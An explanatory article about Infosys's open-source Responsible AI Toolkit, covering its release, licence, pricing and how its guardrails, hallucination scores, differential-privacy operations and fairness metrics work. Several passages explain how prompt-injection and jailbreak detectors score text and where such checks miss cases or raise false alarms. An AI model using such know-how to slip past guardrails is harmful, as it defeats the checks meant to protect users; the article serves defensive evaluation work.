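# The Infosys open-source Responsible AI Toolkit

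## The release of February 2025 and what Infosys said about it

The Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit is a free collection of software modules that check AI systems for leaks of personal data, harmful or biased output, invented facts and attacks. Some modules also try to explain why a model gave the answer it did. Infosys, an IT services and consulting company based in Bengaluru, India, released the code on GitHub on 26 February 2025.

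Infosys mostly builds and runs computer systems for other companies. In the press release for the toolkit, Infosys (2025) reported having more than 300,000 employees, and clients in over 56 countries. Its revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was ₹49,244 crore (about ₹492 billion), according to Free Press Journal's *Infosys Q2 FY27 Results*. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026), citing the company's earnings call, reported that AI work brought in 10.5% of that revenue, up from 8.2% a quarter earlier. Infosys described its business as "next-generation digital services and consulting" in February 2025 and as "AI-first business consulting and technology services" by October 2026 (Infosys, 2026). Because the company sells AI services, its statements about the toolkit also serve as advertising for them.

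### Some terms

Responsible AI loosely means building and using AI in ways that do not harm the people it affects. In the toolkit's documentation, Infosys defines it as use that respects human well-being and ethical principles. For example, Infosys says, a company that installs facial recognition without safeguards may end up spying on people or producing false matches that lead to wrongful arrests.

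Much of the toolkit deals with language models, the AI models behind chatbots, which generate text in answer to a prompt. These models fail in ways that older software does not. They can hallucinate, which means producing a statement that is false, or that their sources do not support, as fluently as a true one. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program first fetches relevant documents and the model answers from those. This helps, but the model can still misstate what the documents contain. A model may also repeat personal data, such as a name, a passport number or an Aadhaar number (the identity number that India issues to its residents). And a user can write a prompt that gets the model to ignore its instructions.

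A guardrail is a check outside the model. It inspects the prompt going in or the answer coming out, and can block or change either.

The toolkit offers its checks through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send a request to another in a fixed format and get a result back. For example, a bank's chatbot could send each customer's message to the toolkit and receive a pass or a fail. The toolkit is also open source, so anyone may read, run and alter the code under the terms of a licence.

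### From the Suite to the toolkit

The toolkit grew out of a commercial product line. On 27 February 2024 Infosys (2024) announced the Responsible AI Suite, a set of more than ten products and services under Topaz, its brand for AI work. It introduced the Responsible AI Office at the same time, a central body that sets the company's strategy on AI risk, maintains its standards and sees that developers follow them. Syed Ahmed heads the Office, and his profile page, *Syed Ahmed*, mentions his work with the international standards committee on AI.

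Infosys sorts the Suite into three parts, Scan, Shield and Steer, which it abbreviates to AI3S. Scan covers monitoring, with one product that tracks new threats and regulations and another that tracks the compliance status of a client's AI projects. Shield covers technical protection. Steer covers advice, including strategy, contract review and plans for an AI crisis. Infosys' *Responsible AI Framework for Ethical Enterprise Innovation* lists the toolkit under Shield with three other offerings: Generative AI Guard Rails, a product for detecting attacks on models, and a "Gateway" service that redesigns a client's workflow so that a person or an alert can catch an AI failure.

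Infosys tested a beta version of the toolkit with outside users before the release. On its product page, Infosys says it offered the toolkit to start-ups, clients, universities and research institutes, industry bodies, civil society groups and government bodies to collect feedback and strengthen the software. It also ran periodic scans for new threats. Infosys released the toolkit publicly on 26 February 2025, a day short of a year after the launch of the Suite.

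The table below lists the main modules. It draws on the toolkit's documentation, including Infosys' *Moderation Layer*, and on SourcePulse's *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit*, a summary of the project's GitHub page.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Moderation layer | Runs guardrails on prompts and answers |
| Moderation models | Supplies trained classifiers to the moderation layer |
| Privacy | Finds and hides personal data |
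| Safety | Detects toxic content and masks nudity |
| Security | Simulates attacks on models and applies defences |
| Fairness and bias | Measures and reduces differences in outcome between groups |
| Explainability | Gives reasons for the outputs of language models and older machine-learning models |
| Hallucination | Scores the answers of RAG systems |
| User interface | Lets people try the checks on text, images, video, audio, files and code |

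Infosys promised somewhat more than this in the press release. It said the toolkit would "detect and mitigate" dangers including copyright infringement and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person). SourcePulse's summary lists no module for either. Nor does OECD's *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes without vetting them. A broader module may check for one or the other, but neither check seems to be a main part of the software.

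### Ethics as a business need

Infosys presented the release mainly as help for business. Balakrishna D. R., the executive vice president in charge of its AI services, had called responsible AI "a business imperative" at the Suite's launch in 2024. In the 2025 press release he said that as AI becomes central to company growth, its ethical adoption is "no longer optional", and that the toolkit would keep businesses resilient and trustworthy. Infosys also combines the moral and commercial cases on the product page, promising public trust and a better return on investment in the same sentence.

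This rests on a reasonable argument. A chatbot that leaks customers' records costs its owner money, so the owner has a selfish reason to check it. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who cannot trace it back to the company, such as job applicants screened out by a biased model. In those cases, the company probably has a business reason to check the model only if a law or press coverage creates one.

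Explaining why the code was free, Balakrishna said that openness would foster a "collaborative ecosystem" for dealing with bias, opacity and security. On the product page, Infosys calls responsible AI a shared responsibility because the AI value chain is complex: one company may train a model, a second build an application on it and a third offer it to the public. MT Newswires' *Infosys Offers Toolkit to Speed Up AI Adoption* (2025) reports that on 31 March 2025, less than five weeks after the release, Infosys offered the toolkit to Salus, an open-source project on reducing AI risks in the networking industry. Infosys' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2026), which contains its answers to an international questionnaire on how companies manage AI risk, lists the toolkit among both the company's research initiatives on trustworthy AI and its projects of social and economic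 benefit.

On its product page, Infosys says that start-ups can use the toolkit to reach the market sooner while avoiding "legal pitfalls", and that large companies can use it to apply one set of practices across many teams and jurisdictions. The press release included endorsements that made similar points from British and Indian government officials and a policy director at Meta.

The boldest of these promises is that the toolkit "ensures regulatory compliance", which software of this kind cannot do by itself. It can test outputs and keep records that a regulator might ask for, but whether an AI system is lawful also depends on what its owner uses it for, what data the owner had a right to collect, and who is responsible for mistakes. Under Scan and Steer in its catalogue, Infosys also sells compliance audits, consulting on upcoming regulations and legal review of contracts, which clients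 would have little use for if the toolkit ensured compliance. Elsewhere on the product page, Infosys makes the more modest and much more plausible claim that automated checks reduce the compliance burden.

### The licence

Infosys offers the toolkit under the MIT License, according to the product page. A December 2025 record of the GitHub repository, *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, lists the same licence. SourcePulse could not find the licence in the project's introductory file, so users who want to check it have to open the separate licence file.

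The MIT License has the same wording everywhere; Bhashini Team@IIT Jodhpur's *MIT License* (2024) is a copy from another Indian project. The license lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software free of charge. The only condition is that all copies or substantial portions keep the copyright notice and the permission text. A rival consultancy could therefore build the toolkit into a paid product without paying Infosys or showing it the changes.

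The software comes "as is", without warranty, and the standard licence text also rules out liability for damages, so nearly all of the legal responsibility falls on the user rather than being shared with Infosys. If a privacy check misses a passport number and the number becomes public, the company that ran the check bears the consequences. This could plausibly happen, since Infosys tells users in its installation notes, *Responsible-AI-Moderation Model*, to change a line of code by hand if the privacy check fails to recognise passport numbers.

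The MIT License covers only Infosys's source code. Several of the guardrails depend on third-party models that do not come with the code. In the same installation notes, Infosys asks users to download seven sets of model files, including models for detecting prompt attacks, toxic language, gibberish and restricted topics. It does not specify a licence for any of the seven.

One of them is fairly easy to trace. The folder name for a restricted-topic model closely matches the name of a text classifier, *deberta-v3-base-zeroshot-v2.0*, which Laurer offers, also under the MIT License. But according to the description of a sister model, *bge m3 zeroshot v2.0*, the models in this series without a "-c" in their names were trained on a broader mix of datasets and licences, and the matching model has no "-c". Whether a dataset's terms bind the users of a model trained on it is an unsettled legal question.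 A company that wants to sell a product that includes the toolkit should look up each model.

### What Infosys sells alongside the free code

Releasing free code suits Infosys because the company makes its money from services. The product page has a contact form for businesses that want help with integration. Many will want it, because the toolkit has no single installer and each module comes with its own instructions. Infosys can also offer them the rest of the Suite.

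Infosys publishes a price for some of this on the Digital Marketplace, where British public bodies buy technology services. It offers "Infosys Responsible AI" there under a purchasing agreement called G-Cloud 14, for £194 to £966 "a unit a day", but does not define the unit in the listing. The range looks like day rates for junior to senior staff, but that is a guess. Educational organisations get no discount.

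The service combines consulting with a guardrails product. Infosys hosts the product in the customer's own Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud account, where a product team supports it. Customers get a dashboard of performance metrics and can compare a model's direct answer with its answer under the guardrails. The service includes planning, performance testing, security risk management and security audits, but not training. The listing is inconsistent about setup. Infosys answers "No" when asked whether it provides setup, but says its planning service includes setup in the customer's systems.

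Infosys calls the guardrails in this listing its intellectual property and does not mention the open-source toolkit. The evidence does not show whether Infosys is charging the British government for different code or for code it gives away on GitHub. The term "intellectual property" fits both cases, because a company that releases code under the MIT License still owns the copyright. Infosys lists Generative AI Guard Rails and the toolkit as separate products under Shield, which suggests some difference between them. But the toolkit's moderation layer has a comparison feature much like the one in the listing, which suggests a common origin. A public body considering the service could ask Infosys what it would get beyond the free version.

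### Which claims anyone can check

The claims about the licence and the modules are easy to check because the files are public. The claim that the toolkit works both in the cloud and on a company's own premises is at least partly true. The installation notes explain how to run the moderation models on an ordinary computer, and Infosys publishes a packaged version for servers. But SourcePulse says the toolkit is optimised for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, and requires a subscription to it. A hospital that installs the toolkit in its own building but uses Azure for some of the checks still sends text to Microsoft, which it may have wanted to avoid.

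The same dependence is also relevant to the claim that the toolkit "supports all AI models". According to SourcePulse, users of other language models have to change the configuration. The claim could still be true in a weak sense, because a check that reads only text works the same way whichever model wrote it. But Infosys also promises consistent performance across different models, and the product page doesn't include the model-by-model measurements needed to support that.

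It has no timings either. Infosys says there that it has tested and optimised the toolkit to reduce latency, the delay that the checks add, partly by skipping some checks and running others in parallel. But Infosys' *How LLM guardrails safeguard your enterprise AI journey* warns that guardrails which ask a language model to judge a text add delay and cost, and that smaller classifiers are faster. The delay must therefore depend heavily on which checks a customer turns on, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket promise of no loss in performance or user experience.

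Infosys calls the beta test "a resounding success" and says everyone involved praised it. The company doesn't give the number of participants, the dates or any measure of success. It also doesn't mention any faults that the testers found, which is odd because the stated purpose of the test was to improve the software.

Infosys is the best source on its own decisions, including when it released the toolkit, which licence it chose, whom the toolkit is for, and what it charges for related work. It is a much less reliable source on how often the guardrails catch a leaked identity number or miss an attack. Judging that requires test results, and neither the press release nor the product page contains any.

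## How the toolkit checks prompts and answers

The moderation layer can check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. In its article on guardrails, Infosys recommends checking both, because one check can catch what the other missed.

A bank that uses the layer for its chatbot would send it each customer's prompt and a temperature, a setting for how much the model's answers vary. The bank can also choose Google or Azure to translate prompts, or leave translation off. If translation is on, according to Infosys's documentation, the layer detects the prompt's language and translates the text into English before running the checks.

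If the prompt passes, it goes to the language model, and the bank can choose to have a safety instruction added to the prompt. One option, "Goal Priority", tells the model to refuse when a helpful answer would be unsafe. The layer then checks the model's answer. The classifiers don't look for attacks in the answer, because Infosys thinks it is unlikely to contain one. The layer also tests the answer's readability and relevance to the prompt, and checks whether the model refused to reply.

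Translation creates a privacy risk. It seems to come before the other checks, so Google or Microsoft would receive the customer's text, including any identity number, before the privacy check has run. Infosys advises keeping some checks in the original language "where needed", and the check for identity numbers looks like a good candidate.

### An example

Suppose a customer writes to the bank in Hindi, giving a twelve-digit Aadhaar number and adding, "you idiots still haven't approved my loan." The layer translates the message and runs its checks. The table shows possible results. The types of check come from Infosys's documentation, but the scores and thresholds are invented for illustration.

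| Check | Result | The prompt fails if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (text meant to override the bank's instructions) | 0.03 | score is above 0.70 | Pass |
| Jailbreak (an attempt to get around safety rules) | 0.18 | score is above 0.60 | Pass |
| Privacy | Aadhaar number found | Aadhaar numbers are on the block list | **Fail** |
| Toxicity: insult | 0.91 | score is above 0.60 | **Fail** |
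| Toxicity: threat | 0.01 | score is above 0.60 | Pass |
| Profanity | 0 words | more than 1 word | Pass |
| Restricted topic: terrorism | 0.02 | score is above 0.70 | Pass |

The bank still has to decide what happens when a message fails a check. In its article, Infosys suggests blocking the text, masking part of it, warning the user, asking for clarification or sending the request to a safer workflow. The bank should probably mask the Aadhaar number, whatever else the message contains. But the customer has a real complaint, and refusing to answer because of the word "idiots" would be poor service. The bank might raise its threshold for insults, or just log them.

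Suppose the bank masks the number and lets the rest through, and the model answers, "Your application is under review. You will hear from us within five working days." This answer passes the checks for personal data and abuse because it contains neither. It might score 65 out of 100 for text quality, which Infosys equates with plain English for readers aged 13 to 15. If the model made up the "five working days", none of these checks would catch it.

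### What does the scoring

All the checks in the table can run as model-based guardrails. A small classifier or an ordinary program examines the text, and the layer compares the result with a limit. Infosys assigns the work as follows in a test file for the service that hosts the classifiers.

The toolkit checks for prompt injection with a classifier built on DeBERTa, a Microsoft model for analysing text rather than writing it. The classifier returns the more likely label and its probability. A harmless prompt might come back as "safe, 0.97", so the moderation layer has to use the label as well as the number. The test file truncates any prompt that exceeds the classifier's maximum length, so a company with long inputs would need to split them first.

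The toolkit checks for restricted topics with zero-shot classifiers, which can score a text against topics they were not specifically trained to recognise. The bank supplies a list of topics, such as "terrorism" and "investment advice", and the classifier scores the text for each one separately. The bank can easily add a topic, though the result may depend on how the topic is worded.

The toolkit checks for toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier from the company Unitary. Detoxify gives separate scores for general toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual explicitness. According to Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints*, its models were trained on data from three competitions on classifying toxic online comments. OPEA's *Toxicity Detection Microservice*, a comparable open-source guardrail, uses a classifier whose training data included both online comments and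 ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Because messages to a chatbot differ somewhat from comments, this classifier may suit a chatbot better, but confirming that would require testing both on the same messages.

The jailbreak check works by similarity. A sentence-embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program then computes the cosine similarity of two vectors A and B:

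cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / 25 = 0.96. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Infosys presumably compares each prompt with stored examples of known jailbreaks, so the check should work best on prompts that resemble those examples.

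Presidio, Microsoft's open-source software for finding personal data, does the privacy check. The test file runs it with the language set to English, which is one reason the translation step is useful.

### Asking a language model instead

Template-based guardrails use a language model to check text. Infosys does not include its templates in the documentation, but *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025), a paper on systems made of several AI agents, includes a typical design. Each prompt gives the model a role, such as an expert at spotting harassment, then a definition of the harm, some examples and the text to check. The paper's guardrails check each text for 11 kinds of toxic content, with a separate model call for each, and count the text as toxic if any call returns "Yes".

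In its article, Infosys says that template-based guardrails are better at reasoning about a user's intent and make it easier to see which policy a prompt broke. They add the most cost and delay when another company hosts the model. Classifiers can run on the customer's own machines, but Infosys warns that they may miss rare cases because they are probabilistic and "predicting the next word". That phrase describes language models, not classifiers. A language model acting as a judge is also probabilistic and can miss cases too.

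*RAIL Guard* (2026) presents another tool with a similar division. Its basic mode screens text quickly with classifiers and simple rules. In its deep mode, a language model explains its scores and suggests improvements.

The toolkit's two types of guardrail, template-based and model-based, both cover prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the documentation, only the template-based list includes fairness and bias, grammar, politeness and the quality of retrieved documents, and only the model-based list includes privacy, profanity, toxicity and restricted topics.

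One of Infosys's suggestions is to use templates on prompts and classifiers on answers. Judging by these lists, that would leave the bank with no privacy check on the prompt, and the Aadhaar number in the example would reach the language model. Infosys also suggests running both types together, which avoids the gap but takes more computation. For personal data, a bank should at least run the classifiers on both prompts and answers.

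### Thresholds and errors

Most of these checks produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a failure. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, part of the documentation for Amazon's competing guardrails, explains that customers who want stricter blocking should set a lower threshold. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bank receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them abusive. At a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity check might catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag 95 harmless messages. At 0.8, it might catch only 30 and wrongly flag 10. The right threshold depends on how the bank weighs letting an insult through against leaving a customer without an answer. It would probably accept many more false alarms to stop a leaked identity number than to stop a rude word.

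False alarms also add up across checks. If a company ran 11 checks that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and the errors were independent, about 10% of harmless texts would fail at least one check (1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.105). Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but turning on every check is still a poor default.

Infosys calls its injection and jailbreak thresholds "dynamic" without saying whether they adjust themselves or the user adjusts them. Its documentation and installation notes give no error rates for any of the guardrails, and there do not seem to be any from outside testers, so users have no published basis for choosing a threshold.

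A useful test would report the guardrail's recall, which is the share of harmful texts it catches, and the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags, both at the same threshold. Recall alone can mislead badly. For example, opus-research first reported that its classifier *Opus Moderation 2*, which is unrelated to the toolkit, caught 99% of jailbreaks. The test used 200 jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. When the developers added 400 legitimate long prompts, the classifier flagged 49.5% of them at a threshold of 0.5. They now warn against using it to block long inputs without a higher threshold.

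The harmless prompts came from the same forums as the jailbreaks, which probably made them harder to tell apart than a bank's ordinary messages would be. The result is not direct evidence about Infosys's classifiers, which may do much better or worse. But it shows that readers could learn little from a single accuracy figure if Infosys published one.

A company can run such a test itself by labelling a few hundred of its own prompts and trying several thresholds. Infosys recommends a similar approach in its article, which suggests choosing checks that are easy to tune on curated examples, keeping logs and reviewing the misses. The article doesn't mention reviewing false alarms, which a company should also do.

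### Checks for invented facts

Several template-based checks deal with RAG systems, which answer from retrieved documents. Context relevance measures whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. If an online shop's chatbot receives a question about refunds and retrieves the delivery policy, that policy should score low, and the program can stop before the model generates an unsupported answer. Two related checks test whether a shortened version of the documents leaves out irrelevant material and whether reordering the documents helped.

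Response completeness measures whether the answer covers every part of the question. Infosys also includes a version "with respect to context", but defines it too vaguely to show exactly how it works. Judging by its name, it seems to test whether the answer includes the relevant information from the documents.

These checks are better at finding omissions than made-up claims. An answer could cover every relevant point in the refund policy, add a made-up discount and still count as complete. To catch the discount, a check would have to compare each statement in the answer with the documents. The toolkit's separate hallucination module may do this, but Infosys does not explain that module's method in the documentation for the moderation layer.

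The moderation layer also offers chain-of-verification, in which a language model checks its own work. *BELL* (Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Infosys's Responsible AI Office, describes the steps. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its facts, answers those questions separately so that the draft does not influence the results, and then writes a final version.

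For example, a user might ask which Indian cities have hosted the Commonwealth Games. The model's draft answer names Delhi and Pune. To test the draft, the model asks what Pune hosted in 2008. The answer is the Commonwealth Youth Games, a different event, so the final answer names only Delhi. In the toolkit, users can set the difficulty of the test questions to simple, medium or complex.

The method helps when a model has learned a fact but did not use it in the draft. It helps much less when the model has learned something false, because the same error can appear in both the draft and the check. It also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

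*BELL* contains a simpler hallucination score as well, and the code for the paper's methods is part of the toolkit:

hallucination score = 1 − 0.8 × (average quality rating) − 0.2 × (average similarity to a reference answer)

An answer with an average rating of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 would score 1 − 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.12, where lower is better. The ratings come from G-Eval, a method in which a language model grades text. The reference answers come from a dataset of responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. The score therefore depends mostly on one language model's rating of the answer and, to a smaller extent, on its similarity to another model's answer. It does not check the answer against the facts. Ahmed and colleagues used the score to compare how well models explain their answers to mathematical problems, which is a different task from measuring how often a guardrail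 misses a false statement.

Even a perfect comparison with the documents would not show that an answer is true. Suppose the shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 but left the old policy in its files. The chatbot retrieves the old policy and answers "30 days". This answer is wrong, even though the document is relevant and the answer is complete and fully supported by it.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a tool that traces statements in an AI system's output back to their sources, has the same limit. In one of Microsoft's examples, it traces a claim about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices to a passage quoting a man named Stein, and returns the verdict "Fully Supported". The verdict would have been the same if Stein had been mistaken. A company that relies on these checks has to keep its documents correct and up to date by other means.

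It is hard to measure whether sources support an answer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Vectara, reports limitations in existing hallucination detectors. Vectara gives a language-model judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, and says this substantially improves the results. Infosys does not mention doing this.

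### Installing it

To set up the classifiers, users have to download the seven sets of model files and also need a separate English-language model for text processing. *Responsible-AI-Moderation Model* specifies version 3.11 of the programming language Python, but the list of required software points to a component built for version 3.9, which users must replace by hand. The resulting service provides guardrails only when the moderation layer, which is installed separately, calls it.

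Users can fix the passport number problem manually by changing a setting on line 98 of a file called service.py from "None" to an empty list. Infosys could have made this small change itself, but the instruction was still in the notes in December 2025, when the company uploaded its *ModerationModelCode* to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The test file loads two topic classifiers from folders that do not match those in the installation notes, so it probably dates from an earlier version. A mistake in one line also makes it always use the same topic classifier, even if the user asks for the other. Infosys may have fixed this in the main program.

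Template-based checks also need a language model, and the toolkit is set up primarily for Azure OpenAI. Infosys has done at least some work on alternatives. Kiran5 posted a copy of the moderation layer on Hugging Face, titled *moderation*, around the end of 2024, shortly before the official release. The code carries an Infosys copyright notice, and one file's name suggests that it runs chain-of-verification with Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

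SourcePulse lists multilingual support as an upcoming feature, while Infosys's documentation describes it as an existing one. Kiran5's copy contains translate.py, so Infosys had apparently written translation code before the release. The toolkit can probably translate other languages into English, while checks that work directly in those languages were still to come. The difference matters because translation can make an insult or a threat milder or harsher. The toolkit also includes security and red-teaming functions that let companies test how well their models resist attack, though SourcePulse lists the advanced ones as both available and upcoming.

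Infosys has added to the moderation layer over time. The documentation lists four additional optional checks, which look for invisible characters, gibberish and computer code, and measure the sentiment of a prompt.

### Errors in the documentation

Some of the documentation is wrong. The "Evaluator Check" entry describes a process for reviewing requests for elevator inspections, repairs and maintenance. The next entry, on an advanced jailbreak check, begins with the assumption that "elevator check" is a typo, followed by a guess at what the check might do. The entry after that, on a "random noise" check, is about listening for unusual noises in elevators. All three entries were still there in February 2026, a year after the release.

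The most likely cause is that someone misread "evaluator" as "elevator", asked a language model to explain the names of the checks and pasted in the replies without reading them. Elsewhere, Infosys writes that its own guardrails "likely involve" comparing answers with quality standards, although a developer should know how its guardrails work. If language models wrote these passages, the passages are examples of the hallucinations that the toolkit is supposed to detect.

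Other entries are merely out of date or off topic. Under "LLM Model", where a user would expect to find which models the software accepts, Infosys discusses how hard it is to explain the outputs of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The choice of model matters because a template-based guardrail can only be as good as the language model that does the judging. Users have to read the code to learn what the evaluator, advanced jailbreak and random noise checks do.

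## How the toolkit handles privacy, fairness and explanations

The moderation layer checks one message at a time, so a bank needs the toolkit's privacy, fairness and explainability modules to strip names from a file of customer records, test a loan model for bias or explain a loan refusal.

### Finding and hiding personal data

The privacy module uses Presidio, the Microsoft software that runs the privacy check on prompts. Presidio finds items with a fixed format by matching patterns. An Aadhaar number, for example, has twelve digits, the last of which is a check digit calculated from the other eleven. About one in ten random twelve-digit numbers would pass that check by chance, so nearby words such as "Aadhaar" help to confirm a match. Names and places have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with a language-processing model that classifies words by their context. Presidio can then replace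 each item with a label, turning "Asha Rao from Pune wants a loan" into "NAME from PLACE wants a loan".

Anyone can use Presidio without Infosys. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI platform, lists it separately. Infosys mainly adds a common interface and a second model for code.

In an image, text-recognition software first reads any words and records where they are. Presidio then searches the words for personal details, and the module covers the matching areas. If the software misreads an 8 in a number as a B, the number no longer fits the pattern Presidio looks for and stays visible. Medical scans get similar treatment because scanners often print the patient's name and birth date onto the picture. Scans in the standard DICOM format also store those details in a header. Presidio's scan tool cleans only the picture, so a hospital has to clean the header separately.

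Source code is harder to search because it contains many words and numbers that look like names and identifiers. For code, the module uses StarPII, a model that the open research project BigCode trained to find names, email addresses, passwords and access keys in programs. Documents are simpler because Presidio can search their text like any other once the software has extracted it.

A text can still identify someone after its identifiers are hidden. "The only dentist in the village, who defaulted in March" contains no name or number, but neighbours would know who it is. Tables of customer data have the same problem.

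### What Infosys calls differential privacy

For tables, Infosys offers four operations under the name "differential privacy". Two of them cannot provide it.

| Operation | Example | Differentially private? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Delete the name column | No |
| Ranges | Replace the age 34 with 30–39 | No |
| Laplace noise | Add a random amount to each salary | Only with enough noise |
| Random flipping | Change some "yes" entries to "no" and the reverse | Only with enough flips |

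Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describe it as a promise that the result will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

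Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148 times, which is a weak guarantee.

Suppressing values or replacing them with ranges doesn't satisfy differential privacy because neither method adds randomness. Suppose the bank deletes names and groups ages, and the published table has one row for a woman in her thirties from a certain village who defaulted. That table appears with probability 1 if her record is in the data and probability 0 if it isn't. No value of ε satisfies the inequality, because e^ε times zero is zero.

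*On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy* lists both operations among the methods that statistical offices have long used to prevent identification. Replacing values with ranges is also the basic step in k-anonymity. *Lecture 4*, from a course on privacy in statistics, defines k-anonymity as making every row identical to at least k − 1 others. These methods can be useful, but the protection they give depends on what an attacker already knows.

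Laplace noise can satisfy the definition if its scale is at least the sensitivity divided by ε. The scale is also the average size of the error. GovTech Singapore defines sensitivity as the most a result can change when one record changes. If the bank publishes only the number of customers who defaulted, one person can change that number by 1, so at ε = 1 the published figure is off by about 1 on average.

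Publishing a whole column requires far more noise. If customers' ages run from 18 to 98, replacing one customer could change an entry by 80 years. At ε = 1 the average error for each person is then 80 years, which makes the individual entries useless, though the mean age of 10,000 customers would still be right to within a year or two. A bank might prefer noise with a scale of 2 years so that the table looks realistic, but that means ε = 40, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ when one customer is replaced.

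Random flipping works best for yes-or-no answers. It meets the definition if each answer has at least a 1/(1 + e^ε) chance of being flipped, or about 27% at ε = 1. The bank can correct for the flips when it counts the "yes" answers. If it flips 25% of answers at random and 40% of the published answers are "yes", the true share is about (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 30%. If the bank flips only 1% of answers, ε rises to 4.6.

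The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* warns that practical systems tend to favour accuracy, with ε values of 2, 4 or 8 for each feature, and that these add up quickly. So a bank that adds noise to several columns has to sum their ε values. If it leaves even one column exact, such as job title, the table as a whole is not differentially private.

Whether the toolkit's noise and flipping provide differential privacy therefore depends on how the code sets them, and users should check this before telling a regulator that their data is differentially private. NIST published its final guidelines in March 2025, partly to help organisations judge such claims by software vendors. Near and Darais compare the difficulty of writing these methods correctly to that of cryptography, and recommend using existing libraries. They also warn that the guarantee is lost if the original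 data is breached, and that the noise can create or worsen bias. Small groups are affected most, because an error of 5 matters far more in a count of 12 than in a count of 10,000.

### Measuring fairness

The fairness module compares how a model treats groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as sex or caste. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the bank approves 60 of the men and 42 of the women.

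Statistical parity difference is the women's approval rate minus the men's, or 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18. Zero would mean equal rates. The disparate impact ratio divides the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. People often judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule, under which anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. The bank would have had to approve at least 48 women to pass.

To reduce the gap, the module can reweigh the data before the bank trains a new model. Each person's weight is the share of all applicants in their group, times the share of all applicants with their outcome, divided by the share who are in that group and had that outcome. Half the applicants are women, 51% of all applicants got a loan, and approved women make up 21% of all applicants, so an approved woman's weight is 0.50 × 0.51/0.21 ≈ 1.21.

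| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, approved | 42 | 1.21 | 51 |
| Women, refused | 58 | 0.84 | 49 |
| Men, approved | 60 | 0.85 | 51 |
| Men, refused | 40 | 1.23 | 49 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 51%. Reweighing changes only what the next model learns, so the 58 women still don't have their loans. That model may still treat women differently if it uses information correlated with sex, such as career breaks.

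Unlike these figures, equalized odds takes into account who would have repaid. It requires the same approval rate for men and women among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Suppose 60 men and 42 women would have repaid, and the bank approved only those people. It satisfies equalized odds but fails the four-fifths rule. If 60 women would have repaid and the bank approved only 42 of them, the approval counts are the same, but the bank fails equalized odds because it turned away 30% of the creditworthy women and none of the creditworthy men. A bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it usually has to estimate equalized odds from incomplete data.

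The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring. In *Risky Analysis*, the non-profit World Privacy Forum's review of AI governance tools, Kaye and Dixon (2023) object to software that turns the rule into a general test of fairness. The guidelines allow for exceptions, so a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can count as discrimination, and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the head of the US agency that enforces the rule called it "a check" and warned employers against relying on it alone. The rule has no special authority outside American hiring, for example over loans in India.

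The ratio can also change sharply when the groups are small. If the bank approves 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but moving one approval from a man to a woman raises it to 1.

Kaye and Dixon also discuss "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair on each attribute separately but not on their combinations. Suppose a bank approves 80% of upper-caste men and lower-caste women, and 40% of lower-caste men and upper-caste women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 60% for men, for women and for each caste. The module's measures would not show the disparity unless the user compared the four groups directly.

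All of this requires the bank to know each applicant's sex or caste, information that privacy rules may discourage it from collecting. A company that runs the privacy module first could delete the column that the fairness module needs.

### Rating bias with a language model

Text and images, such as advertisements and photographs, have no approval rate, so the module sends them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with a prompt asking it to rate their bias. A job advertisement for "a young, energetic salesman", for example, should get a poor rating for both age and sex. This method works like a template-based guardrail and also depends on the model doing the judging.

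The rating applies to one item at a time. If an image generator draws 100 surgeons and all of them are men, each picture may be fine on its own. A company would have to count across the whole set to find the bias.

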